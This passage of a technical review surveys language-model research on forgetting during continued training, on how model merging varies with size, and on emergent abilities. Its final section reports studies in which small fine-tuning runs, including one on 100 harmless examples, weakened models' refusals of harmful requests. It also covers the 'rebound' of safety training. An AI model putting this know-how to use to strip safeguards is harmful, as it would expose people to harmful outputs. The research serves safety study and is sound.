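Targeted repairs worked much worse. In runs without replay, removing only the drift that the unused tokens' embeddings shared reversed less than 5 per cent of the forgetting. The model had apparently adjusted to that drift during training. Moving every weight by the same proportion undoes both the drift and the adjustment, but removing the drift alone leaves the adjustment in place.

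A similar correction can take place during training. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tested a method called Reptile, which moved the weights nine tenths of the way back to an earlier position after every 500 batches. Without replay, Reptile lowered the average final loss at all four model sizes and added almost no compute. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it cut the rise in English loss from 0.70 to 0.20 nats, the same as 50 per cent replay did. In the 6-billion-parameter model, which forgot little even without Reptile, English loss rose by 0.20 nats with the method and 0.10 without it.

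## Whether the merging results hold for real-world and numerous experts

In the PaLM-2 and Qwen2.5 experiments that favour large models, a single team trained all the experts, using much the same recipe and clearly separate tasks. In practice, people often merge downloaded experts that different developers made with different data and methods. Some were trained far longer than others, and some make conflicting changes to the model. Studies closer to these conditions show no reliable advantage for larger models, although the models they compare rarely differ only in size.

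### Experts from many developers

Hitit et al. collected 12 publicly released fine-tuned versions of each of four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). Some of these specialise in medicine, finance, Japanese or home automation. The Llama 3.2 3B versions include one trained for safety and one that its developer altered so that it would stop refusing requests.

The researchers merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, with 15 groups of each size, and then all 12 together. They scored the merged models on 16 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, science and medicine. They therefore tested whether a merge improves on the base model overall, whereas the PaLM-2 experiments measured how much of each expert's own skill survived.

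Only 12 of the 48 fine-tuned versions scored higher than their base model. Of the six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the base. The table gives average accuracy on the benchmarks.

| Base model | Base accuracy | Average change in a single fine-tuned version | Change after merging all 12 with task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3 | −0.85 | +0.89 |
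| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | −1.28 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | −1.34 | +0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | −0.97 | +0.74 |

The larger Llama model gained more than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model gained slightly less than its smaller counterpart. The comparison is rough because each base model had its own set of experts and the sizes range only from 3 to 8 billion parameters. Hitit et al. also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual version for three of the four base models. That result is doubtful for the two Qwen models because, in the published figures, most individual versions score higher than the supposed best one.

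The other methods do more to control conflicts between experts. Besides TIES, they include TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting, which split the change in each weight matrix into independent directions and then realign those directions or adjust their strengths. Model Stock moves the base model only part of the way towards the plain average of the experts. The fraction of the distance it covers is

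t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

where N is the number of experts and θ is the typical angle between their task vectors. With 12 experts and a cosine of 0.5, Model Stock goes 92 per cent of the way. If the task vectors are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.01, it goes only 11 per cent. It therefore leaves the base almost unchanged when the experts have little in common, and in these experiments accuracy hardly changed either.

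Hitit et al. suggest that the newer methods fail because they assume each expert has a distinct task, so that its changes form an orderly set of directions. Task arithmetic does not assume this. In their setup, it effectively averages the experts' changes, which keeps the merged model close to the base. Task arithmetic gave about the same gain with Subspace Boosting as without it.

### Five skills at two sizes

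In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their own experts, but for harder and more practical skills than many earlier studies had used: following instructions, mathematics, languages other than English, coding and safety. They trained one expert per skill from each of eight base models: the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion). They then merged the five experts from each base model.

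The researchers measured how much of each expert's score the merged model kept on that expert's task, and how much of the base model's score it kept on unrelated tests of general knowledge, reading and translation. The table averages the published results over eight merging methods, one of which the researchers tried in two versions.

| Base models | Experts' scores kept, smaller model | Experts' scores kept, larger model | General scores kept, smaller model | General scores kept, larger model |
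|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, pre-trained | 70.8% | 90.2% | 96.9% | 74.7% |
| Llama, pre-trained | 69.2% | 83.6% | 93.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 89.2% | 99.3% | 101.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 95.1% | 90.9% | 92.2% | 86.4% |

He and colleagues conclude that merging works better in larger models, and suggest that tasks compete more for the limited capacity of small ones. The results for pre-trained models support the conclusion, but among the instruction-tuned Llama models, the smaller one kept more of its experts' scores with every merging method. After plain averaging, the smaller model satisfied 56.0 per cent of the prompts in an instruction-following test, compared with 37.5 per cent for the larger one.

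Base model quality again mattered at least as much as size. Replacing the pre-trained 3-billion-parameter Llama with its instruction-tuned version raised the share of expert performance kept from 69.2 to 95.1 per cent, while moving to the pre-trained 8-billion-parameter model raised it only to 83.6 per cent.

On the unrelated tests, the larger model lost more of its original ability in all four comparisons. This is most likely because He and colleagues trained the larger experts at five times the learning rate of the smaller ones, although larger models usually get a lower rate. The larger experts had probably moved further from their base and forgotten more before the merge. The larger mathematics experts also went through an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

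The higher rate makes the larger models' lead on the experts' tasks hard to interpret. It could have made merging harder, which would make the lead more impressive. But it could also have weakened the experts, which would make their scores easier to match. The merged 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma model outperformed its experts with five of the nine procedures, so some of those experts may have been poor.

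Localize-and-Stitch copies only the most important part of each expert's changes into the base model. Its developers had recommended copying 5 to 10 per cent, but He and colleagues found that larger models needed more than 10 per cent. This counts against the idea that large models have room to keep each task in its own small set of weights. He and colleagues suggest that larger models spread what they learn over more of their weights.

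### Merging collapse

Averages can hide merges that fail badly on one task. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, call such failures merging collapse, meaning that a merge can't preserve what its experts could do separately. They set no exact cut-off, but measure the damage on each task as

merging loss = (score of merged model / score of that task's expert − 1) × 100%

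If an expert scores 80 and the merged model scores 60, the loss is 25 per cent, written here without the minus sign.

The researchers fine-tuned models from three families on eight language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. They then merged all eight experts from each base model. The table gives the average loss after plain averaging.

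| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3B: 17.3% | none | 8B: 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 13.7% | 7B: 17.4% | 14B: 19.0% |
| T5 | Base: 29.0% | Large: 26.3% | XL: 20.0% |

Losses rose with size in the Llama and Qwen families and fell with size in T5, an older family with a different architecture. They also varied much more between tasks than between sizes. The merging method could change the pattern too. With TIES, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost the most, at 26.1 per cent, and the 14-billion-parameter one lost 18.6 per cent.

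The results for individual tasks explain nearly all of the rise in Qwen. In one task, WNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence implies a second one in which a name replaces a pronoun. The loss on WNLI was 48 per cent at 3 billion parameters, 75 per cent at 7 billion and 85 per cent at 14 billion. The largest merged model answered only 12.7 per cent of these two-option questions correctly. Guessing would get about 50 per cent, so the model's errors must have been systematic. The published scores are all multiples of 1/71, which suggests that the test had only 71 questions.

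On the question-matching task, the merged models scored between 62 and 64 per cent at all three sizes. The larger experts had scored higher before merging, so they lost a greater proportion of their score, much as in Luo and colleagues' experiments. On the other six tasks, the average loss was 6.0, 6.0 and 6.3 per cent, from smallest to largest, so size made almost no difference.

Cao and colleagues also downloaded 64 LoRA experts for Mistral-7B and merged them in 25 random groups of eight. In two thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30 per cent. Only one group stayed within 10 per cent of its experts' performance on every task. This shows that collapse is common when people merge many experts without checking whether they are compatible. The experiment doesn't test the effect of model size, because every expert had the same 7-billion-parameter base.

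The choice of tasks to merge mattered much more than the choice of merging method, although DARE did far worse than the other methods in several models. In one group, an expert lost 70.8 per cent of its score after a TIES merge. Replacing it with either of two more compatible experts reduced the worst loss in the group to less than 20 per cent.

### A limit set by hidden states

To explain why experts on some tasks merge poorly, Cao and colleagues looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes inside its layers. Two experts may compute very different hidden states from the same text. A merged model computes only one set of hidden states for that text, so it can't match both experts.

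Let Δ be the largest distance between any two experts' hidden states, averaged over inputs (strictly, the root of the mean squared distance). If the merged model were closer than Δ/2 to both of those experts, they would be closer than Δ to each other, which is a contradiction. So for at least one expert,

squared distance from the merged model ≥ Δ² / 4

For example, if two experts are 10 units apart, every merged model is at least 5 units from one of them, whatever the merging method. The theorem also gives a limit in the other direction. Some weighted average of the experts has a squared distance from every one of them of at most

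[d / (2(d + 1))] × Δ²

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. Larger models usually have a larger d, but this hardly matters. The factor in front of Δ² is 0.4998 when d is 2,048, as in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and 0.4999 when d is 5,120, as in the 14-billion-parameter one. Size could still matter if it changed Δ, but the researchers compared hidden states only in Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B.

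The second limit rests on two strong assumptions: that averaging the experts' weights also averages their hidden states, and that every such average has a low training loss. If the second assumption held, merging would cause little collapse. The first limit needs neither assumption, but a shift in hidden states doesn't always change a model's answer, so this limit doesn't determine how much accuracy a merge will lose.

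The experiments give the idea some support. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B experts. Pairs with more similar hidden states lost less performance under four of the five merging methods. Four measures of conflict between the experts' weights, including how often their changes had opposite signs, showed no statistically significant relationship with the losses. With only 28 pairs, though, the test could have missed a weak relationship.

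### Estimating the damage from the weights

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that one property of the weights does give a useful warning. For each weight, the researchers calculate how much the experts' changes vary around their mean, then average this variance over many weights to get I. Their interference score is

score = c × √(I / K)

K is the number of experts, and c, usually 1/K, is an extra factor that shrinks the average change before it is added to the base. The score estimates how much random disturbance the merge would add to a typical weight. It rests on the assumption that the experts share a useful signal and otherwise differ by independent noise.

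If two experts' changes typically lie 0.01 above and below their mean, then I is 0.0001, and with c = 0.5 the score is 0.5 × √(0.0001 / 2) ≈ 0.0035. That is above 0.0019, the level at which the researchers predict serious damage.

The researchers tested the score on 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning that the merged model fell more than 10 points below the base on six general tests or became very bad at predicting ordinary text. The other 15 ended no more than about a point below the base, and some improved on it. The score exceeded the threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and for none of the others. For 14 of the merges, the researchers made their predictions before testing the model, and 12 of those predictions were correct.

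One of the misses suggests that the score leaves out how far the experts have moved from the base. Merging Qwen2.5-Coder with its own instruction-tuned version lowered the average from 68.1 to 39.3. Both experts had moved a long way from the base in much the same direction, so the variance between them was small. A simpler measure, based on the average squared size of the experts' changes, separated all 22 outcomes correctly. In these merges, the distance the experts had moved predicted damage better than the variance between them.

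The study includes two pairs of experts at two model sizes each.

| Experts merged | Model size | Base score | Merged score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code, both instruction-tuned | 1.5B | 56.3 | 37.1 | −19.2 |
| Mathematics and code, both instruction-tuned | 7B | 68.0 | 56.0 | −12.0 |
| General assistant and code, both instruction-tuned | 3B | 60.7 | 61.5 | +0.8 |
| General assistant and code, both instruction-tuned | 14B | 71.9 | 72.9 | +1.0 |

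The larger model lost less in the mathematics and code merge, which is some evidence that size helps. But the merge still damaged it, and the choice of experts mattered much more than size. When the researchers used versions of the 7-billion-parameter experts without instruction tuning, the loss was 18.5 points, nearly as large as in the small model.

Model size doesn't appear in the interference score, and it has almost no effect on the hidden-state limits. In both accounts, a larger model would be safer only if fine-tuning changed its weights or hidden states less.

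### Why the two accounts of collapse differ

The two studies define damage differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether weights can predict a bad merge. Cao and colleagues compare the merged model with each expert, while the interference study compares it with the base. Suppose a base model scores 50 on a task, its expert scores 90 and the merged model scores 50. The merged model has lost 44 per cent of the expert's score, which is a collapse by Cao and colleagues' definition, but the merge is harmless by the interference study's definition because the score matches the base model's.

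The two studies also used different experts. Cao and colleagues tested the weight measures on experts that they had fine-tuned from one model on one set of language tasks, so the experts may have varied little in how far they had moved from it. The merges in the interference study ranged from lightly fine-tuned experts to ones with extensive further training, which makes distance a much more useful predictor. The studies largely agree on sign conflict. Cao and colleagues found no clear relationship between it and damage, and in the interference study, the destructive merges had less of it than many harmless ones.

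The two definitions matter most when there are many experts. In one series of tests in the interference study, merges of two to eight experts based on Qwen2.5-7B always stayed within a point of the base. But averaging already divides each task vector by K, and setting c to 1/K divides it by K again, so with eight experts each task vector enters the merge at 1/64 of its original size. This makes damage to the base unlikely, but it may also remove most of what the experts learned.

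PRISM, a repair that the researchers propose, has a similar limitation. It keeps only the largest parts of the average change and shrinks them. This raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics and code merge on the general tests from 49.5 to 67.8. However, the repaired model solved only 30.2 per cent of a set of harder mathematics problems, compared with 38.2 per cent for the base model and 53.6 per cent for the mathematics expert.

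### Experts trained for longer

An expert usually moves further from its base model as training continues, so it may become harder to merge even as it improves on its own task. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* tested this with two experts based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one further pre-trained on Japanese web pages and the other on summaries of biomedical papers.

During the first billion tokens, the interference score rose roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, so four times as much text doubled it. After one billion tokens, the interference score was 0.0007, and the merged model scored 55.4 on the general tests, close to the base model's 56.1. If the trend had continued, the interference score would have crossed the danger threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens.

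The researchers then trained both experts on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. The experts' score rose to 0.0052 and the merged model fell to 35.8. A developer who looked only at each expert's own performance would have missed this, because each got better at predicting text from its own domain.

The learning rate rose before the merge failed, so this experiment doesn't show that longer training alone ruins a merge. A high rate isn't always harmful, though. Raising the learning rate tenfold for a pair of briefly fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter experts increased their score about eightfold, but the score stayed well below the threshold and the merge was harmless. The long-training experiment also used only one model size, so it can't show whether experts based on a larger model could train for longer before merging fails.

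### Merging at 111 billion parameters

Almost all of these models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether merging becomes dependable in much larger ones. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) merged experts based on the 7- and 111-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command A. The experts specialised in code, mathematics, other languages, or using retrieved documents and tools.

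Each merge joined two models at a time, using plain averaging, SLERP or TIES. In 240 merges of two 7-billion-parameter models, plain averaging was best 96 times, SLERP 88 times and TIES 56 times. The researchers used these results to train a selector, a small model that predicts which method will work best. It compares the two models' weights, attention patterns and internal activity, along with their predictions on a small set of sample texts. For merges of three or more models, the selector also chooses the order in which to merge them.

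The order matters because each step gives equal weight to its two inputs. If three models are merged this way by plain averaging, the first two each contribute a quarter of the final weights and the third contributes half. An expert added early is therefore diluted more than one added late, whatever the model's size.

Bolton and colleagues measure how much of a performance gap merging closes. The gap is the difference in score on a task between its expert and the models trained for other tasks. If the expert scores 80 and the others 40, a merged model that scores 60 closes half the gap. Unlike the PaLM-2 scoring, this measure doesn't favour models with high starting scores. Averaged over tasks, the selector's merges closed 65.0 per cent of the gap, compared with 41.8 per cent for the best single method used every time.

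Without any retraining, the selector also reduced the performance lost relative to the task expert in three-way merges at 111 billion parameters. Bolton and colleagues tested 100 such merges, built from 18 experts. Merging therefore still lowered performance at this size, and the choice of method or order still affected how much. In the PaLM-2 experiments, by contrast, four methods gave nearly equal results at 64 billion parameters. Those experiments merged all the experts at once, so order could not affect the results.

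### The conditions behind the size advantage

How far the experts have moved from their base model seems to matter most. The PaLM-2 and Qwen2.5 studies avoided mixing lightly trained experts with heavily trained ones. The mathematics and code experts had moved much further, and merging them was destructive at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Using a larger model may make such a failure less severe, but developers can't rely on it to prevent one.

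Larger models' advantage also depends on the base model and on which abilities are measured. In *MergeBench*, it was clearest for models that had only been pre-trained, and it reversed for instruction-tuned Llama models. It appeared on the tasks the experts were trained for, but general abilities suffered more in the larger models.

Larger models can keep their advantage when many experts are merged, since the largest instruction-tuned PaLM-2 models coped well with eight. But plain averaging dilutes each expert's changes at any model size. Whether enough of those changes remain depends on how capable the base model already is and how compatible the tasks are. The public collections that people merge in practice may lack a capable base model, compatible tasks or both.

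## Whether gains from merging appear only above a certain size

Some researchers report that merging can create abilities none of the merged models had, but perhaps only when the models are large enough. The claim comes mainly from a materials science project. In *Fine-tuning large language models for domain adaptation* (2024), Lu, Luu and Buehler adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to the field. They tried continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of preference training (DPO and odds ratio preference optimization), then merged the resulting models with SLERP. Merged models scored higher on tests of materials knowledge than either of the two models they were made from.

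A model with 1.7 billion parameters didn't show this benefit. Lu and colleagues conclude that very small models "do not necessarily" gain new capabilities from merging, and that size may be an important part of the explanation.

One small model can show that merging doesn't always help, but not that size is the reason. The 1.7-billion-parameter model came from a different family, so it also differed in architecture and pre-training. The two larger models are almost the same size, and no model between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters was tested, so the results would fit either a sudden jump at 3 billion or a steady rise. The small model also scored highly for reasoning depth, clarity and quantitative precision in open-ended conversations, so it wasn't weak in every way.

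A merged model can also beat both its parents by luck. If all three models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the merged model will score highest about one time in three. If a researcher tries five such merges of the same parents and reports the best, it will beat both parents about five times in seven.

### Better than both parents

The idea of a size threshold comes from work on emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Performance typically stays close to chance until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters.

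Whether a merged model beats both its parents is a separate question, because the comparison is between models of the same size. A merged model can score 72 when its parents scored 68 and 70 without gaining a new ability. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), a merged clinical model trained on 64 radiology reports summarised new ones about as well as the unmerged clinical model trained on 256. Needing about a quarter as many reports is useful, but both models could do the task.

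A merged model can even beat its parents by being average. Suppose a question requires both knowledge of materials and careful reading of instructions. One parent gets the knowledge right 90 per cent of the time and the instructions 50 per cent, and the other does the reverse. If the two skills are independent, each parent answers 45 per cent of the questions correctly. A merged model halfway between them has 70 per cent on each skill and answers 49 per cent. In general, if the parents' success rates are a and b, the gain is

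((a + b) / 2)² − ab = ((a − b) / 2)²

This gain depends on how much the parents differ, not on model size, and a little interference can erase it. If interference lowers each skill from 70 to 66 per cent, the merged model answers only 44 per cent of the questions correctly, fewer than either parent. Slightly more interference in small models could therefore turn a gain into a loss, and a researcher who checked only whether the merged model beat both parents would see a size threshold.

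Wei and colleagues also use "emergent" for techniques that don't help, or even do harm, until the model is large enough, which is closer to the claim about merging. One of their examples is instruction tuning, which made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at 68 billion. But another group soon got the same benefit from smaller T5 models, and developers now routinely instruction-tune models with less than a billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears can change with better data or training.

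### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If mistakes are independent and the answer counts only when every token is right, then

accuracy = p^L

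The table gives an invented example of this for merging. Answers are ten tokens long, and merging raises per-token accuracy by 5 points in every model.

| Model | Accuracy per token, before → after merging | Whole answers correct, before → after merging | Gain in whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% → 55% | 0.1% → 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| Second | 60% → 65% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.7 points |
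| Third | 70% → 75% | 2.8% → 5.6% | 2.8 points |
| Fourth | 80% → 85% | 10.7% → 19.7% | 9.0 points |
| Largest | 90% → 95% | 34.9% → 59.9% | 25.0 points |

Merging prevents the same number of mistakes in every model, an average of half a wrong token per answer. But on a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right with or without merging, while the largest would get about 25 more right, so merging would seem to work only in large models.

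Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On multiplication and addition problems, the sudden improvement in larger models became gradual when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, relied on either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice score that gives no credit for coming close.

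They conclude that some reported emergent abilities are products of the measurement, not that emergent abilities are impossible. They object to inferring a sudden change inside the model from a sudden change in its score. Strict scoring may still be the right choice for users, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

### A threshold in loss rather than size

The main reply is that some jumps remain even when performance is measured on a gradual scale. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pre-trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On eight of the 12 test datasets, performance improved steadily as pre-training loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of school mathematics, performance stayed near chance until the loss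 fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. They found the same threshold with this measure and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but a model can lower its score without knowing more. With four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models never did better than 0.75.

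This reply supports a threshold, but not a fixed one in model size. Models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss performed about equally well. For a given amount of pre-training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that ever larger models would approach, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, the smallest model that has it has

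N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With invented values of N₀ = 1 billion, α = 0.5, η = 2.2 and L∞ = 1.7, the threshold is 4 billion parameters. If more pre-training text lowers L∞ to 1.5, the threshold drops to about 2 billion. Any threshold for merging might move the same way, so a well-trained small model could benefit from merging even when a larger, poorly trained one doesn't. That would fit the earlier evidence that the quality of the base model matters at least as much as its size.

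Some tasks do require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, however researchers score it. Standard merging doesn't change the number of layers, so it can't remove this limit. A merged model that applies one expert's skill to the result of another's might need enough layers to do both in sequence, in which case this gain from merging would have a real size threshold. But no one has shown that this explains the materials science results.

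### Gains in small models

Merging can help models well below 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues fitted loss curves for merging that are smooth from 0.5 billion parameters upwards, and the benefit of adding experts didn't grow with size. Loss results alone can't rule out a size threshold for merged models' performance on tasks, because Wei and colleagues found that loss could improve steadily while test scores stayed near zero. Task results are therefore more useful.

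In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) of Amazon Web Services report such results for Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They trained LoRA experts for mathematics, code, instruction following, non-English languages and safety, and merged all five at each size. The table shows how far the merged model's average score on the four skills other than safety fell below the average score of the matching experts. Each expert in the table is the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text from its own domain.

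| Merging method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 3.8 points | 2.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Greedy soup | 8.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.9 points |
| TIES | 3.9 points | 5.7 points | 8.1 points |
| DARE with TIES | 4.4 points | 7.5 points | 7.7 points |

Greedy soup adds experts to the merge one at a time and keeps each only if the merged model performs better on held-out data. The table omits plain averaging because the published scores for the 2-billion-parameter model are identical to those of the smallest model, probably by mistake.

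With task arithmetic, the shortfall shrinks steadily as models grow. On the three skills with a published base score at every size (all but code), the merged models kept about 35, 67 and 89 per cent of the experts' average improvement over the base models, from the smallest size to the largest. The gain looks gradual, although three sizes from one family can't establish the shape of the trend.

With TIES, however, the shortfall grows with size. This may be partly because of how long the experts trained. TIES worked best with experts trained past their own best point, for 1.5–3 times the usual number of steps in the smallest model and 3–5 times in the largest. Stopping every expert at its own best point therefore suited the small models better. Plain averaging generally worked best with experts stopped early, and lost 14 to 23 points on average when they trained for five times the usual length.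 A study that used only one merging method and one stopping rule could therefore find that merging improves or worsens with size, depending on which method and rule it used.

Some merged models also beat the expert for the skill being tested. Kozodoi and colleagues tested multilingual ability with the ARC science questions. The model merged by task arithmetic beat the multilingual expert by 3.1 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 3.6 at 2 billion and 5.8 at 4 billion, and it beat the base model at every size. The smallest of these models is less than half the size of the one that failed to show a similar benefit in materials science. The comparison is imperfect because the published results don't include the other four experts' ARC scores, and one of those experts may have done better than the merged model. In mathematics, the merged model scored at least 11 points below the expert at every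 size.

Doll and colleagues built their medical models by combining continued pre-training with a SLERP merge, which is closer to the materials science recipe. One of the two models that improved on health conversations had just 0.6 billion parameters, which is weak evidence against a minimum size. Hitit et al. also found a gain from merging public models with 3 billion parameters. These results make it unlikely that merging in general needs 7 billion parameters to be useful, though some particular ability could still have a threshold.

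### Telling a threshold from a slope

A decisive experiment would repeat the materials science recipe on one family of models at six or more sizes, with several between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers would calculate

gain = score of the merged model − score of the better parent

To test whether gains from merging appear only above a certain size, researchers would need to tune the learning rate, training length and merging method separately for each model size, and repeat the training several times. They should choose the best merge on one set of questions and report its score on another, so that large models don't appear to gain just because researchers tried more merges of them.

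The test would also need to be large. Suppose the merged model and the better parent differ on 20 per cent of n questions, with one right and the other wrong. The standard error of the gain is then about √(0.2 / n). With 2,000 questions it is 1 point, which is barely enough to detect a 2-point gain. With 100 questions it is 4.5 points, and a real 2-point gain would usually go unnoticed.

Researchers would need to score each answer on whether it is fully correct and on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If there is a true threshold, the gains from merging on both scores should stay near zero in small models, then rise sharply between the same two sizes each time the researchers repeat the training. If the effect is gradual, the gain in probability should already be visible in small models and grow steadily with size, even if the number of correct answers jumps.

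Finally, the researchers could save copies of the larger models during pre-training and merge experts made from those copies. If merging starts to help at a certain pre-training loss, it should fail for a large model saved early, as it does for a fully trained small model with the same loss. If the benefit depends on size itself, the large model should gain from merging even at that early stage.

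## Whether larger models keep their safety training better

A large model could keep its general knowledge through later training and still stop refusing harmful requests. It gains that knowledge from pre-training on trillions of tokens, but learns to refuse mostly from a much smaller amount of post-training. Evidence that larger models forget less of what they learned in pre-training therefore doesn't show whether they keep their safety training.

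Fine-tuning can quickly weaken a model's safety training while leaving most of its general ability intact. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. The models still seemed to detect harmful requests. In their later layers, the signal favouring refusal grew much as before, but the signal favouring compliance grew sooner and ended up stronger. Refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in one set of final-layer weights, while answers to science questions became 1.2 times as sensitive. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning had overridden the safety training without erasing it.

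### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a theory of why models lose their safety training first. They call language models elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they had after pre-training.

The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that gives the next token a probability of p can store that token in −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at a probability of one half and three bits at one eighth. Learning to predict text is therefore equivalent to learning to compress it. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it saves the most bits overall by favouring the patterns that make up most of its training data. Pre-training text vastly outweighs safety data, so when a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to the safety data suffers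 most. Ji and colleagues summarise this as

|D₁| × (change in KL₁) ≈ |D₂| × (change in KL₂)

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the amounts of pre-training and safety data, and each KL is the divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If there is 1,000 times as much pre-training text as safety data, a disturbance that raises the first divergence by 0.001 nats raises the second by about 1 nat. In the Olmo 3 models, all the assistant training together used less than 1 per cent as much text as pre-training, so the ratio for safety data alone would be well over 100.

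The theorem assumes that the frequencies of different answers follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical weakness. It also describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and the order strongly affects forgetting. The ratio in the formula depends on the sizes of the datasets, not the size of the model, so the claim that elasticity grows with model size rests on experiments.

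### What the elasticity experiments found

Ji and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models return to an earlier state more easily than they move to a later one. They fine-tuned Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters and saved three copies of each during training. They then trained earlier copies on answers generated by later ones, and later copies on answers generated by earlier ones. Training loss was lower for returning to an earlier state in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions use different texts, so part of the gap could arise because the earlier copies' answers are easier to predict.

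In a second set of experiments, Ji and colleagues tested what they call rebound. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't limited to safety.

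Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiments on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence of a general trend, and Ji and colleagues leave measuring whether elasticity strengthens with size to future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the finding and extends the theory to single training examples, but it cites the same experiments for the effect of size.

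The experiments also don't distinguish a return to old behaviour from fast learning of new behaviour. The second stage taught the models to give unsafe answers, and a larger model may have learned to do this from fewer examples. Training on text unrelated to safety would separate the two explanations better.

Ji and colleagues also compared copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training and found stronger rebound in the later ones. The theory predicts this, because more pre-training text makes the safety data a smaller share of the total. But Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training makes small models easier to damage in general, which could also explain the result.

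### Safety data can matter as much as the model

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a more detailed account of rebound. In the simplest version of their formula, the pull on a model's behaviour is

rebound = −s × Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) × Σ uᵢ²

Here s is the probability that the model will give a safe answer, aᵢ is the probability of each possible next token among safe answers, and uᵢ is the same among unsafe ones. A negative result means a pull away from safety. The sums of squares are large when the model has only a few ways of answering. Suppose s is 0.9 and unsafe answers have ten equally likely next tokens. If safe answers also have ten, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. If safe answers have only two equally likely next tokens, it is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44, more than five times as strong.

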